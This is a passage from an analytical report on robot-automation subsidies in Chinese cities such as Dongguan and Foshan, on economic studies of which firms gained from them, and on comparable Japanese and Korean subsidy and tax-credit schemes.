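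The Dongguan government office's *Action Plan for Promoting "Replacing Humans with Machines" (2014–2016)* (2014) listed cutting staff first among its four aims, ahead of efficiency, quality and safety. The city's targets for 2016 were 1,000 to 1,500 finished projects, renovation at more than half of its larger industrial firms, and output of at least 110,000 yuan per worker. Firms could reach the output-per-worker target by producing more or by employing fewer people, and the city counted either as success.

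Dongguan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year, which subsidized up to 15 percent of a firm's investment. Its rules ran from August 14, 2014 to the end of 2016, according to *Commercial Information Circular No. 754/2014* (Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, 2014). *The Current Situation, Problems and Path Selection of "Machine Replacing People"* (Song and Shen, 2018) gives 15 percent as the rate for equipment made in Dongguan and treats it as an incentive to buy local, which implies that the rate for other equipment was lower.

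Firms received most of the help after they had bought the machines. A firm declared a project to the city, bought and installed the machines with its own or borrowed money, and collected the subsidy once it had finished. This protected the city from paying for machines that never arrived, but the subsidy did little for firms that could not borrow, since they had to find the full price first. Dongguan tried to help such firms with interest subsidies, support for leasing, and a scheme in which the city approved a project, a bank lent against that approval, and the city then released its money.

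Firms that imported machinery could claim a separate subsidy of 2 percent of its price, with a minimum payment of 10,000 yuan and a maximum of 1 million yuan a year. The furniture maker in the worked example would have received nothing, because 2 percent of its 400,000-yuan robot is 8,000 yuan, which is below the minimum. Important projects also got priority for land and faster approvals, which can be worth more than cash in a crowded city.

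Dongguan aimed the program at "above-scale" industrial firms, with annual sales of more than 20 million yuan, and especially at labor-intensive ones in industries such as electronics, furniture, garments and shoes. Other cities made the size limit a formal condition. Shantou, a poorer port in the east of the province, required applicants to be above scale, registered in the city and in good standing, and to keep proper accounts, according to the city government's guide to its measures for private firms. The city budgeted 100 million yuan for machine substitution and two other schemes combined for 2015–17.

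Applicants in Dongguan reported how much they were investing, how much of that was spent on local machines, and how they expected staffing and productivity to change. Many hired accounting firms to prepare their claims. The 71,000 job cuts credited to the program were therefore forecasts, as the city's industry bureau told China Daily in early 2016. By then, 1,032 firms had applied.

Firms declared 881 projects in 2015, worth 7 billion yuan, according to Song and Shen. More than half cost 5 million yuan or less, and only 33 cost more than 30 million. A fund of 200 million yuan would cover less than 3 percent of the total investment. Firms spent 1.27 billion yuan of the total on Dongguan-made equipment, and a 15 percent subsidy on that equipment alone would come to 190 million yuan. Either the city spent far more than its announced budget, or most projects received much less than the headline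 rate. Half of the eight robot-using factories that Sharif and Huang studied in late 2015 had received a subsidy.

An estimate by local authorities also gives reason to doubt that the subsidies were needed. According to Shine, they estimated that a batch of projects worth 4.2 billion yuan would eliminate more than 30,000 jobs and pay for itself in two years. The investment comes to about 140,000 yuan per job, compared with 250,000 yuan for each job the furniture maker's robot replaced. A 15 percent subsidy would shorten a two-year payback by less than four months. Firms that believed the estimate would have had little need for the subsidy, though it might have mattered to those that doubted it.

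In January 2016 the city set a more ambitious goal of automating 80 percent of its manufacturers by the end of 2018, China Daily reported. Taken literally, that meant more than 64,000 firms, but only about a thousand had applied in the program's first year and a half. Officials probably meant the few thousand above-scale firms, as in the 2014 plan. The article doesn't specify how much a factory had to automate, so a plant with one new machine might have counted as much as one with a robotic line.

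### Foshan and Shunde

Foshan, on the other side of Guangzhou from Dongguan, ran a program with similar tools. It subsidized 12 percent of the price of local machines, a lower rate than Dongguan's, and 8 percent of the price of outside machines. This preference for local machines was fairly mild, because after subsidies a Foshan-made robot would cost a buyer no more than an outside one if its list price was up to 4.5 percent higher.

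The two cities differed more in their industry than in their rules. Dongguan had thousands of contract manufacturers without their own brands. Foshan had large domestic companies, such as the appliance makers Midea and Galanz, and an equipment industry that could sell to them. In late 2015 the central government made Foshan a national pilot city for upgrading manufacturing. Foshan's officials concentrated on equipment makers. Those companies' investment rose 58.7 percent that year and their output rose 15.9 percent to 593 billion yuan, according to Huanqiu's *From "Manufacturing" to "Smart Manufacturing", Foshan Sets Sail*.

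In the provincial robot plan, the commission listed Shunde, a district of Foshan with a strong appliance industry, as a robot production base alongside the province's major cities. It gave Shunde a research institute and a testing center, and asked it to promote robots in about nine local industries, from furniture to auto parts. Robot makers in Shunde had customers, a laboratory and subsidies close by, whereas Dongguan had to build up much of its equipment industry while subsidizing demand.

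### Why cities competed to subsidize

Chinese local leaders are promoted by superiors who judge them partly on growth and investment. In 2014 Dongguan's economy grew by about 7.6 percent, short of its target of about 9 percent (China Daily 2015), and its leaders set a goal of doubling the city's output by 2025. Subsidized machinery adds to measured investment as soon as a firm buys it, well before anyone can tell whether it has raised productivity.

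Each year of the renovation drive, the provincial government divided its investment target among the cities, which could divide their shares among counties. It inspected each city's investment total, growth rate and number of participating firms, and ordered a new statistic so that renovation investment could be compared across cities. Dongguan in turn required its towns to report their machine-substitution projects, and the results were an important reference in the annual assessment of the towns' industrial investment.

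The provincial robot plan reached places with little obvious need for robots. The commission named industries for all 21 of the province's larger cities, including knives and scissors in Yangjiang, stone-cutting in Yunfu and seafood processing in Zhanjiang. It wanted at least one provincial demonstration project in each of the outlying cities, and more in the richer cities of the Pearl River Delta. An official in Yangjiang therefore had a reason to find a robot project even if local knife makers weren't asking for one.

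Cities also wanted to make the robots. The South China Morning Post's *Risk and reward in running the delta's factories with robots* (2014) reported that Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Dongguan each aimed to become the country's leading production base, although none had yet acquired the core technology. The province planned three to five robot bases and described six candidates. It expected its whole robot industry to reach 60 billion yuan by 2017, growing 25 percent a year. At that rate it would reach about 117 billion by 2020. Guangzhou alone was aiming for more than 100 billion by then, and Dongguan for 70 billion from robots and other intelligent equipment. The targets used different definitions, but the cities were unlikely to all reach their goals.

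Local governments also worried that factories would leave. In a survey cited by the *South China Morning Post*, 32 percent of Hong Kong manufacturers planned to move their plants out of the delta within three years because of labor costs and shortages. One of them, Jiali Group, decided to stay in Dongguan after spending 50 million yuan on 200 robots. A city is better off keeping a factory with fewer workers than losing it, so a subsidy can be worthwhile locally even if the factory would only have moved to another province and the country as a whole gains nothing.

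### What went wrong

Local preference was the most common flaw in the design. About 43 percent of the policies that Ma identified paid only for locally made robots, and another 28 percent paid more for them. In a city that subsidizes only local machines, at the average rate of 17.5 percent, a local robot priced 20 percent above an equally good outside one is still slightly cheaper for the buyer. The subsidy then partly pays for the local maker's higher costs. If the outside robot is better, the factory may also end up buying the worse one.

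Dongguan's factories spent only 18 percent of their 2015 investment on local equipment, which Song and Shen attribute to weak local suppliers. About 70 percent of the city's robotics companies had output of 50 million yuan or less, only two exceeded 500 million, and many depended on other companies for key components.

Robot makers could receive public money at several stages. A 2016 guide to Guangdong and Dongguan's technology subsidies lists up to 8 million yuan for leading robot manufacturers, 5 million for a major research project, and an award of 15 percent, also up to 8 million, for newly developed industrial robots. Awards of this last kind usually go to the maker, so if a Dongguan factory bought such a robot with its own 15 percent subsidy, public money could on paper amount to 30 percent of the price. According to a 2015 report by He, experts warned that many robot makers relied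 on subsidies to stay in business and that withdrawing the money could hurt the delta. Subsidies made up a large share of listed robotics firms' profits a year later, which suggests that the warning was sound.

There is less evidence of fraud. Song and Shen list forged application materials and rent-seeking by company staff among the risks of using intermediaries, but they describe no case. The provincial industry department (2022) told cities to guard against fraudulent claims, but its letter concerned rewards for manufacturing investment in general. Neither source shows how common cheating was in the robot programs. Exaggeration is better documented. The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei found firms that overstated what their robots did. Officials relied on applicants' own forecasts and wanted large numbers themselves, so neither side had much reason to correct exaggerations.

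Song and Shen warn that new equipment could become obsolete within two or three years, which would raise depreciation far above the 12 percent in the furniture example. Skilled operators were also scarce. Only about 42 percent of Dongguan's technical workers had middle or senior qualifications, compared with more than 75 percent in cities such as Suzhou and Wuxi. One manufacturer told Sharif and Huang that its new computer-controlled machine tools worked efficiently only with careful planning and good software. The purchases led the firm to start an apprentice track.

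### From replacing workers to AI

When the fund's rules expired at the end of 2016, Dongguan kept paying subsidies but described them differently. The city's *Work Plan for an Intelligent Manufacturing Ecosystem* (2017) linked its efforts to Made in China 2025 and described intelligent manufacturing as the main route to upgrading. In December, the *Measures for the Special Fund for Economy and Information Technology* (2017) divided the money among intelligent, green and service-oriented manufacturing. The city's industry bureau would review applications and inspect finished projects before paying.

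The central government's 2021 robot plan kept up the pressure to meet numerical targets, with a target of 500 for robot density by 2025. Density had reached 392 in 2022 by the count then in use, so officials had good reason to think they were on course. In Guangdong, part of the incentive shifted from machines to industrial investment in general. In its 2022 letter, the province offered city governments a reward of up to 2 percent of their new industrial investment and threatened to cut off any city that filed its papers late.

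Dongguan's current scheme has more central government money behind it. According to the Dongguan industry bureau's draft rules, its renovation fund stems from national pilot programs that began in 2024 and an approval from the industry ministry in 2025. The bureau's guide for applicants offers up to 20 percent of a project's investment, excluding tax, and covers robots, inspection equipment and AI. The city pays part of the money during the project, settles the rest after an inspection, and reclaims any overpayment. This suits firms with tight credit better than the 2014 rules, under which most of the reward came afterwards.

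But under the guide, only firms in electronics, electrical machinery and general-purpose machinery can apply. This excludes makers of furniture, garments and shoes, which were all on the 2014 list of industries Dongguan wanted to automate, although their local robot suppliers might be eligible.

From September 2025 to the end of 2027, Guangdong's newest rules subsidize up to 40 percent of the cost of research equipment and software for state-level manufacturing innovation centers, which develop technology for a whole industry. Each center can receive up to 50 million yuan. The 40 percent figure reported in Jiemian's *Guangdong offers subsidies of up to 50m yuan for AI, robotics innovation* is misleading, because a factory that buys robots for its production line does not qualify for that rate. The same funds can, however, support open-source software communities and demonstration projects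 in which firms use AI to upgrade production.

Factories can still apply for the older kind of subsidy. For 2026, the year China also issued guidelines on AI and employment, Guangzhou's industry bureau invited firms to apply for equipment rewards and for subsidies on loan interest, insurance and leasing. A firm can combine an equipment reward with one of these subsidies. The bureau gives priority to the province's strategic industries, exporters, and companies that lead a supply chain, so a small workshop replacing its first workers has to compete with the kinds of firm that can most easily finance a robot themselves.

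## What the Chinese subsidies added and which firms gained

The cities' counts of applicants and investment do not show how much of the automation would have happened without the subsidies. Officials had little reason to find out, because every funded project counted toward their targets. Economists have tried to estimate that share from surveys, patents and company records.

### Robot users without a subsidy

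The most direct evidence comes from the China Employer-Employee Survey, which Cheng and colleagues helped to run. The survey team randomly selected 20 districts in Guangdong and 20 in the inland province of Hubei, then selected firms within each district, giving districts and firms with more workers a better chance of selection. In 2016 the team surveyed 1,115 manufacturers, 84 percent of those eligible. The median firm had 160 workers.

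Of these firms, 8.6 percent, or about 96, had used robots in 2015. Of those, 15 percent, or about 14, reported a subsidy specifically for robots. Even if none of the 14 would have bought a robot without the subsidy, the subsidies explain at most 15 percent of the firms that had robots. Firms that paid higher wages or had more workers quit were more likely to use robots, so many had a good reason to automate without help.

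The 15 percent limit is on the share of firms that were subsidized, and a few of those firms may have bought a large share of the robots. It also covers only a single early year, when Dongguan's fund was about twelve months old, and leaves out firms subsidized under a broader heading such as technical renovation. The share was somewhat higher, at 22 percent of automating firms, in the survey's next round, which Cheng, Drozd and colleagues used to estimate how firms respond to machine prices.

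To see whether firms close to the state were more likely to automate, Cheng and colleagues also compared firms of similar size and capital per worker in the same industry and province. State-owned firms, 12 percent of the sample, were about 4 percentage points less likely to use robots than other firms, perhaps because they respond less to market pressure. Firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 2.4 points more likely to use them, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 4.8 points, more than half the average adoption rate, when the researchers controlled for the firms' other characteristics.

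Party membership was associated with higher spending on robots, but not clearly with spending on machinery in general. Connected firms may have found it easier to get robot subsidies, or their bosses may have been more eager to follow a government campaign. The survey included only about 14 subsidized firms, too few to distinguish between these explanations. Firm size mattered more than politics. A firm one standard deviation larger than average was 8.3 percentage points more likely to have robots.

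### Cities with and without subsidies

Ma compared cities instead of firms, drawing on a Peking University database of Chinese laws and administrative documents. An algorithm kept a city's document if three consecutive paragraphs contained a term for robots or smart equipment, enough detail to show how much a buyer would get, and an explicit statement that the money was a subsidy. This produced the 244 policies from 2014 to 2023. Few of them set conditions. About 7.5 percent of all the policies required an investment of more than $15 million, and 6.3 percent reserved the money for firms that the local government had picked.

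Ma then compared 63 cities that introduced a subsidy by 2020 with 219 that had not. The subsidizing cities were much more industrial and had about seven times as many robot patent applications on average, so a simple comparison would not isolate the effect of the subsidy. Ma therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds an artificial comparison city for each group of cities that started in the same year. The comparison city is a mix of cities without subsidies, weighted to follow the same path as the subsidizing cities before the policy began. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of the subsidy.

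| Outcome in subsidizing cities | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Robot patent applications | +13.6% |
| All patent applications | No clear change |
| Newly founded robot makers | +29.5% |
| Newly founded manufacturers | −14.0% |
| Newly founded firms in all sectors | No clear change |
| Number of large industrial firms | No clear change |
| Large firms' revenue | +7.8% |
| Large firms' total assets | +6.4% |
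| Large firms' employment | +5.8% |

"Large" here means above scale, roughly the top 10 to 20 percent of industrial firms. Their revenue grew faster than their employment, so they needed fewer workers per yuan of sales even while they hired. The employment figure excludes smaller competitors, which may have cut jobs.

Most of the effects grew over time. Robot patents were about 7 percent higher in the first year of a subsidy and about 50 percent higher three years later. The number of new manufacturers fell most in the industries that use the most robots, by 28 percent in cars and 37 percent in electronics. Ma measures the results on a scale close to logarithms but reads them directly as percentages, which exaggerates large falls, so the drop in electronics is closer to 31 percent.

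The results for all patents and all new firms make it unlikely that Ma's estimates simply reflect a general boom in the subsidizing cities. They do less to rule out the effects of other industrial policies. Cities that subsidized robots in 2015 were often in provinces that also paid for technical renovation, so the estimated effect of the robot subsidies includes the effect of both policies.

Ma also argues that when a city started its subsidies was unrelated to how its robot sector was doing, and supports this by comparing 23 cities that had subsidies by 2016 with 40 that adopted them later. Ma describes the two groups' paths before 2014 as parallel. Su (2025), in *Discussion of “How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?”*, disagrees, pointing out that the gap between the groups was already widening before the first subsidy. Su's conference comments address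 a later version of the paper, which Ma wrote with Yuxiao Hu. The estimates in the table use cities without subsidies as the benchmark, so they do not depend on that comparison. But if cities tended to subsidize robots when their robot industry was already growing quickly, some of the growth that followed would have happened anyway.

### The missing robot counts

Ma infers robot use from the robot industry because no city-level figures on robot use are published. About seven in ten of the policies favored local machines, so extra demand should reach local robot makers, increasing the number of these firms and the patents they file.

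The local preference that makes this inference possible also weakens it. If Dongguan pays only for robots made in Dongguan, a factory there may cancel an order with a Shenzhen supplier and buy locally. Dongguan then gains robot makers and patents, but its factories have no more robots than before. Guangdong and its cities also paid robot makers directly, so some new firms may have come for that money. Ma's figures are fairly good evidence that cities that paid subsidies got a bigger robot industry, but much weaker evidence that their factories automated more. The growth in large firms' assets is consistent with their buying more machines, but total assets also include buildings, inventory and cash.

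Direct counts exist for an earlier period. *Tax Cuts and Firms' Use of Industrial Robots* (Liu, Zhao and Kou 2025) matched customs records to the accounts of about 189,000 manufacturers between 2004 and 2012. Imports were a reasonable measure of robot use then, because Chinese brands had only 8.7 percent of the home market in 2012. In 2008 China cut the tax rate on domestic firms' profits from 33 to 25 percent, the new common rate for domestic and foreign firms. Private Chinese firms' robot purchases then rose by 0.0033 per firm per year relative to those of foreign-owned firms, or about one extra robot a year for every 300 firms. The average was only 0.0039, so this was an increase of about 85 percent.

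Liu and his co-authors attribute the rise to the relative cost of labor. China gives firms extra tax deductions for employing certain workers, and a lower tax rate makes those deductions worth less, so labor becomes relatively more expensive. Their study supports the idea that fiscal incentives can lead firms to add robots, but it can't show how many the subsidies added, because its data end two years before the first city in Ma's list began paying them.

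### Why cheap credit matters

Ma explains the uneven gains through the price that each firm pays for money. In the simplest version of the model, a unit of machinery costs a firm:

(1 − subsidy) × rental cost + the firm's own extra borrowing cost

The rental cost is the same for every firm. The extra borrowing cost, which includes the cost of not getting a loan at all, is high for firms that banks distrust and close to zero for firms they like. Firms with high borrowing costs therefore automate fewer tasks before the subsidy. The subsidy lowers only the rental cost.

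Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine's rental cost is 100 yuan and the subsidy is 20 percent. For a company with easy credit, the cost falls from 100 to 80 yuan, or 20 percent. For a workshop that pays another 100 yuan in extra borrowing costs, it falls from 200 to 180 yuan, or 10 percent. If machines make up 40 percent of the company's total costs and 20 percent of the workshop's, the company's total costs fall by about 8 percent and the workshop's by about 2 percent. Competition then lowers the market price by an amount between the two, so the workshop loses customers and profit even though it received the same rate of subsidy. According to Ma, the number of new manufacturers fell because people thinking of founding similar workshops could expect the same result.

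Su questions how the subsidy enters this formula. If the subsidy reduces the amount a firm has to borrow, it should also lower the extra borrowing cost. The workshop's cost would then fall from 200 to 160 yuan, the same 20 percent as the company's, and its total costs would fall by about 4 percent instead of 2 percent. The company would still gain more, but only because it uses more machines. Which version is right depends on when the city pays. Dongguan's 2014 rules, under which the city paid after the purchase, fit Ma's formula, while the city's current scheme is closer to Su's alternative.

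Su also asks whether the large firms in Ma's data have cheap credit or are simply efficient. Large firms could gain more even if every firm borrowed on the same terms, because they can spread the cost of installing and programming a robot over more output. Liu and his co-authors found that the 2008 tax cut also raised robot use more in large and productive firms, and they explain the effect of size this way. If they are right, better access to loans would help small firms but would not close the gap.

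### How large a subsidy pays off

To quantify the trade-off, Ma built a larger model of Chinese industry in which people choose between working for a wage and running a firm, and richer owners borrow more cheaply. Accounts from 2010 suggest that credit problems raised the cost of using capital by about 50 percent for a firm with average assets. Ma then simulated subsidies of different sizes. The row on extra robots below is calculated from Ma's results by dividing the increase in robot demand by the new total, which gives the additionality of a subsidy that every buyer receives.

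| Subsidy rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demand | +13% | +28% | +65% | +113% |
| Extra robots as a share of all subsidized robots | 12% | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| Output | +0.32% | +0.63% | +1.23% | +1.70% |
| Total factor productivity | −0.52% | −1.11% | −2.40% | −4.11% |
| Number of firms | −0.02% | −0.07% | −1.27% | −2.56% |
| Wages | −0.25% | −0.56% | −1.44% | −2.77% |
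| Welfare | +0.23% | +0.23% | −0.58% | −3.22% |

With a 20 percent subsidy, about four in ten subsidized robots would not have been bought otherwise, so the public pays roughly half the price of a robot for each one the subsidy adds. The true share of extra robots is probably lower. Ma estimated how strongly firms respond to price from the years 2010 to 2013, when the number of robots in China grew by 36 percent a year and their price fell by about 8 percent a year, and attributed all of the growth to the price. But manufacturing wages were also rising fast in those years, and if they caused some of the growth, firms respond less to a discount than the model assumes.

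The subsidy raises output by adding machines, but it lowers total factor productivity, which here compares what the economy produces with the most it could produce from the same machines and workers. Productivity falls because too many of the new machines go to firms that already had plenty. Average automation rises from 36 to 58 percent of its efficient level under the 20 percent subsidy, while the spread between firms widens by 49 percent. Revenue rises by 5.3 percent in the top tenth of firms and falls by 1.7 percent in the bottom half.

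The spread also reinforces itself, because owners with little capital overcome their credit problems by saving, and many begin by saving from wages, which the subsidy pushes down. Ma calculates that without this effect, output would rise by 1.60 percent instead of 1.23.

The welfare figures in the table weight every household equally. They show a gain from subsidies of up to 10 percent and a loss at 20 percent. Interpolating between Ma's results puts the turning point at about 13 to 16 percent, just below the average Chinese rate of 17.5 percent. If only the worst-off household is counted, welfare falls at every rate, by 3.75 percent even with a 5 percent subsidy.

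Su notes that these thresholds depend on whether the most productive firms are also the ones short of credit, which the paper does not discuss. If they are, a subsidy that moves production toward firms with easy credit wastes a lot. If the firms short of credit are mostly unproductive, the economy loses little when they shrink. The model also leaves out local preference, and including it would make the subsidies look worse.

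### Picking firms that were already ahead

Research on wider programs suggests that much of the money went to firms that were already doing well. *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, covers about 1,700 listed manufacturers. Before the national strategy began, the firms that later took part were already more productive than the others and received more subsidies. Taking part had little effect on their productivity or innovation.

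Wu and Shi (2026), in *How Do Technical Renovation Subsidies Promote Industrial Intelligence?*, report more positive results for listed manufacturers. They identified renovation subsidies in companies' accounts for 2012 to 2022 and related them to an index that combines robots with software, research spending, patents and the local digital economy. Subsidized firms scored higher, but the effect is small. The largest subsidy in the data was worth 0.35 percent of a firm's assets, and by their main estimate it raised the index by about 4 percent of a standard deviation. A second method, meant to correct for stronger firms being more likely to get subsidies, gives an effect four times as large, which is still modest. The index also estimates each firm's robots partly from figures for its whole industry, so it is no better a count of robots than Ma's patents.

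The results on which firms gained are mixed. The subsidies eased credit problems most for firms in their growth phase, where, according to Ma's theory, the money would be most useful. But large and state-owned firms produced more automation and AI patents from the subsidies than small and private firms did.

Sun and Jiang (2024), in *Policies by Category*, find that Chinese industrial policy did more to spread intelligent manufacturing among less competitive firms, regions and industries, and that support for demand worked better than money for research. The first finding conflicts with Ma's model, in which the firms with the worst credit respond least. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measures, since a weak firm can automate quickly and still lose customers to a rival that automates more. The studies also cover different policies. Sun and Jiang include measures such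 as protection for inventions, while Ma studies purchase subsidies that were mostly open to every buyer at one rate.

Su suggested using the model to test whether subsidies reserved for small firms or firms short of credit could keep the gain in output without widening the gap. Cities offer little experience to compare with the results, because only about 1 percent of the 244 policies that Ma found tied the money to a firm's size.

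## How Japan and Korea subsidized robots

Japan has supported robot buyers since 1980, at first with leasing, cheap loans and tax breaks. Since 2024 it has also paid small firms that are short of staff up to two-thirds of the cost of labor-saving equipment. Korea has relied mainly on a dedicated tax credit for robot buyers, which it has offered since 2002. In 2017 the government decided to cut that credit for larger firms, and newspapers called the change a "robot tax".

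### Japan's leasing company and tax breaks

In 1980 Japan introduced special depreciation for robots and gained a robot leasing company. Case studies of Japanese industrial policy by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, call it the Japan Robot Leasing Corporation, or JAROL. Leasing spares a small workshop the full purchase price, and it can also lower the yearly cost if the leasing company borrows at a lower interest rate than its customers. For the furniture maker in the earlier example, a lease financed at 5 percent interest instead of 8 would save as much as a 15 percent subsidy would. Low-interest loans to small firms lower the cost in the same way, but the firm is stuck with the robot if it doesn't suit the work.

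Special depreciation lets a firm deduct more of a machine's price from its taxable profit in the first year and less later. The total deduction stays the same, so the firm gains only by paying tax later. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real effects of Taxation*, considers a $100,000 machine with a ten-year life, a 24 percent tax rate and a 5 percent discount rate. An extra 40 percent deduction in the first year is worth about $1,800 more than ordinary depreciation. A 3 percent tax credit, which is subtracted directly from the tax owed, is worth $3,000.

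By the same arithmetic, Japan's tax breaks were modest. In 2017 small firms could choose between a 7 percent credit and 30 percent special depreciation, according to *Overview of the 2017 Tax Reform for Small Firms* (2017), published in a printing industry magazine. On Braun's assumptions the credit is worth $7,000 and the special depreciation about $1,400, so the credit was better for any firm that qualified and owed enough tax to use it. The most generous write-off, the immediate one, lets a firm deduct the whole price in the first year and is worth about $4,500. Japan extended it to larger firms in January 2014 and withdrew it from them in 2017. Small firms could still use it if the government had approved their investment plan, and in 2017 the government widened the list of eligible equipment to suit service businesses as well as factories.

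All these breaks were worth 7 percent of the price or less, compared with an average of 17.5 percent for Chinese city subsidies. There appears to be no public estimate of how many robots the 1980 measures added. Japan's high robot density is weak evidence that the measures worked, because the country also had large car and electronics industries and many of the leading robot makers.

### Robots outside the factory

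Japan's New Robot Strategy of 2015 set targets for the robot market instead of for jobs or labor costs. It aimed to raise yearly sales from about 660 billion yen to 2.4 trillion by 2020, with half of the new total from outside manufacturing. Nursing care was one of its main areas. Care homes receive regulated fees under public insurance, so they cannot simply raise prices to fund higher wages when they are short of staff.

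Japan's prefectures subsidize equipment for care homes, such as lifting aids and sensors that monitor residents at night. The national government provides two-thirds of the money and the prefecture one-third, and each prefecture decides how much support to offer. A care home's subsidy therefore depends partly on its location, as a Chinese factory's does. The equipment helps with tasks that strain workers' backs or keep them up at night, and a home does not have to cut staff to receive a subsidy.

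### The labor-saving subsidy of 2024

Japan's closest equivalent to the Chinese campaigns is the Small and Medium Enterprise Labor-Saving Investment Subsidy. The government issued the program's first rules on March 29, 2024, and had revised them ten times by March 2026, according to the revision history in the 2026 rules for catalog orders. The Small and Medium Enterprise Agency says the subsidy is meant to help firms that are short of workers invest, increase sales and efficiency, and then raise wages.

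The program offers two types of subsidy. Under the catalog type, a small firm picks a standard product from an official list and can receive up to 15 million yen. The list includes ticket machines, cleaning robots, steam ovens for restaurants, surveying instruments and driverless carts, so the money reaches many businesses that would never buy an industrial robot. Under the general type, a firm proposes a custom system, such as cameras and AI that inspect tiny car parts, and can receive up to 100 million yen.

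For the general type, the state pays half of the cost for most small and medium firms and two-thirds for the smallest firms and those in financial recovery. Once the subsidy reaches 15 million yen, the state pays one-third of any further cost, according to an April 2025 leaflet on the general type. A firm on the half rate that spends 60 million yen therefore gets 25 million, or 42 percent. If it qualified for the 100 million maximum, it would have to spend 285 million yen to reach it, and its average rate would be 35 percent, twice the average Chinese rate.

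The subsidy is harder to get than in most Chinese cities. A panel of outside experts compares firms' business plans and selects the better ones, according to the June 2026 application rules for the general type's seventh round. The rules instruct firms to write the plans themselves and warn against advisers who charge excessive success fees. A similar advising trade grew up around Dongguan's program. A firm that resells a subsidized machine or uses it for another purpose must return money to the state.

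The catalog type's early rules also required proof of a labor shortage. A firm could show that its employees had averaged more than 30 hours of overtime in the latest month, that it had advertised a job without filling it, or that its workforce had shrunk by at least 5 percent in a year. Layoffs did not count toward the 5 percent, so a firm could not cut its staff and then present the cut as a shortage. Firms with other reasons could apply but faced a stricter and slower review.

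The rules did less to protect jobs after the purchase. Each firm had to plan for labor productivity growth of 3 percent a year for three years, where productivity was the sum of operating profit, staff costs and depreciation, divided by the number of employees. Suppose a firm has 20 employees and that sum is 100 million yen, or 5 million per employee. If two employees leave and a machine does their work, with the sum unchanged, productivity rises 11 percent, to 5.56 million yen. That is more than the 9.3 percent the firm needed over three years, even without raises or higher sales.

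### Tying subsidies to wages

Japan ties some of its subsidy terms to pay. Under the general type, a firm that commits to large wage increases gets a higher limit on its subsidy, and only such firms can reach the 100 million yen maximum. A concession linked to the minimum wage raises the subsidy rate from one-half to two-thirds. Firms can still receive money without promising such large increases.

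A separate grant for larger projects covers up to one-third of the cost, with a limit of 5 billion yen, for companies with no more than 2,000 employees. Projects must normally cost at least 2 billion yen. The grant has a stricter condition: average pay per person in the subsidized business must then rise by at least 5 percent a year for three years, according to the program's overview for its 2026 round. A company that misses the wage target it set in its application must repay part of the subsidy in proportion to the shortfall, unless the cause was beyond its control, such as a natural disaster.

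A firm's average wage can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If five workers earn 3 million yen a year and five earn 5 million, the average is 4 million. If a machine replaces three of the lower-paid workers, the average for the remaining seven is 4.43 million, almost 11 percent higher. The wage condition therefore gives the remaining workers a claim on the gains but does not stop the firm from cutting jobs. The government may consider that acceptable in a country where employers struggle to hire.

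In a growth model by Ikeshita, an economist at Kyushu University, a higher automation subsidy raises the return on capital but does not change wages in the long run, so a subsidy alone may not raise wages. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet published a test of the Japanese program. Such a test would need several years of data on wages and jobs, ideally for both the firms that the panel chose and those it rejected. The first buyers' three-year reporting periods are only beginning to end.

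In 2026 Japan's economy ministry renamed its subsidy for business software the "digitalization and AI adoption subsidy", according to a Japan Medical Association notice to doctors (2026). Medical corporations with up to 300 regular employees and private practices with up to 100 can apply.

### Korea's robot law and plans

Korea's robot policy has aimed mainly at building an industry. The stated purpose of the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) is to improve citizens' quality of life and the national economy by developing robots and spreading their use. The current version, which the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) administers, provides for basic plans, a policy council, financial support and industry statistics.

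The ministry writes a new plan every five years. The fourth, for 2024 to 2028, calls for training 15,000 specialists who can work with both hardware and software. By 2030 the ministry aims to raise the local share of advanced robot parts to 80 percent and grow the industry to more than 20 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Robot Parts Localization Rate Reaches 80%... Training 15,000 Convergence Talent*. These goals resemble the part of Made in China 2025 that supports domestic robot makers. They concern the growth of the robot industry, and cutting jobs in Korean factories would not in itself help meet them.

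From 2014 the Korean government also helped small manufacturers pay for "smart factories", in which sensors and software connect the machines and track orders. It usually covered up to half the cost and aimed for 30,000 of them by 2022. A firm could qualify by installing software to manage production, so the number of smart factories, like the number of projects in Dongguan, does not measure how much work machines took over.

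### The tax credit and the 2017 reform

For larger firms, the main incentive was a tax credit for "productivity improvement facilities", which Korea introduced in 2002. The credit reduced a firm's corporate tax in the year it bought the equipment, and a firm that owed too little tax to use the full credit could carry the rest forward for up to five years. Robots were already common in Korean factories by 2002. Korean firms installed 5,462 in 1993, more than half as many as firms in the much larger United States.

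| Size of firm | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

Depending on the industry, a firm with yearly sales of up to 80 to 150 billion won, roughly $70 million to $140 million, could qualify as small. But a small company in a large business group usually counted as a larger firm, which stopped conglomerates from claiming the higher rate through their subsidiaries. Large firms still used the credit more often. Braun cites tax data from Kang and co-authors showing that almost 25 percent of large firms claimed it, against about 5 percent of small ones.

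The finance ministry announced the cut on August 2, 2017, and completed the bill on August 29, according to KPMG's *Korean Tax Update* (2017). On August 7, Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (2017) described the cut as a first move that might help slow automation. Other newspapers in Korea and abroad repeated the "robot tax" label.

"Tax" is a loose name for the change because Korea reduced the discount some firms received on robots and never charged firms for owning or buying one. A Korean-made robot cost about $22,000 on average, so a large firm's credit fell from $660 to $220. A 5 percent tax, close to what some of the economists discussed earlier recommend, would have added $1,100 to the price. Economists call the reform a "quasi-robot tax" because a smaller discount, like a new tax, makes robots more expensive relative to workers.

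The word "robot" is just as imprecise. *A Study on the Special Taxation System for Promoting Corporate Investment and Start-ups* (Han and Lee 2019, Korea Legislation Research Institute) lists the equipment that qualified for the credit. This equipment included automated machinery and systems for managing supply chains, customer relations and company knowledge. Telephone companies could also claim the credit for mobile network equipment.

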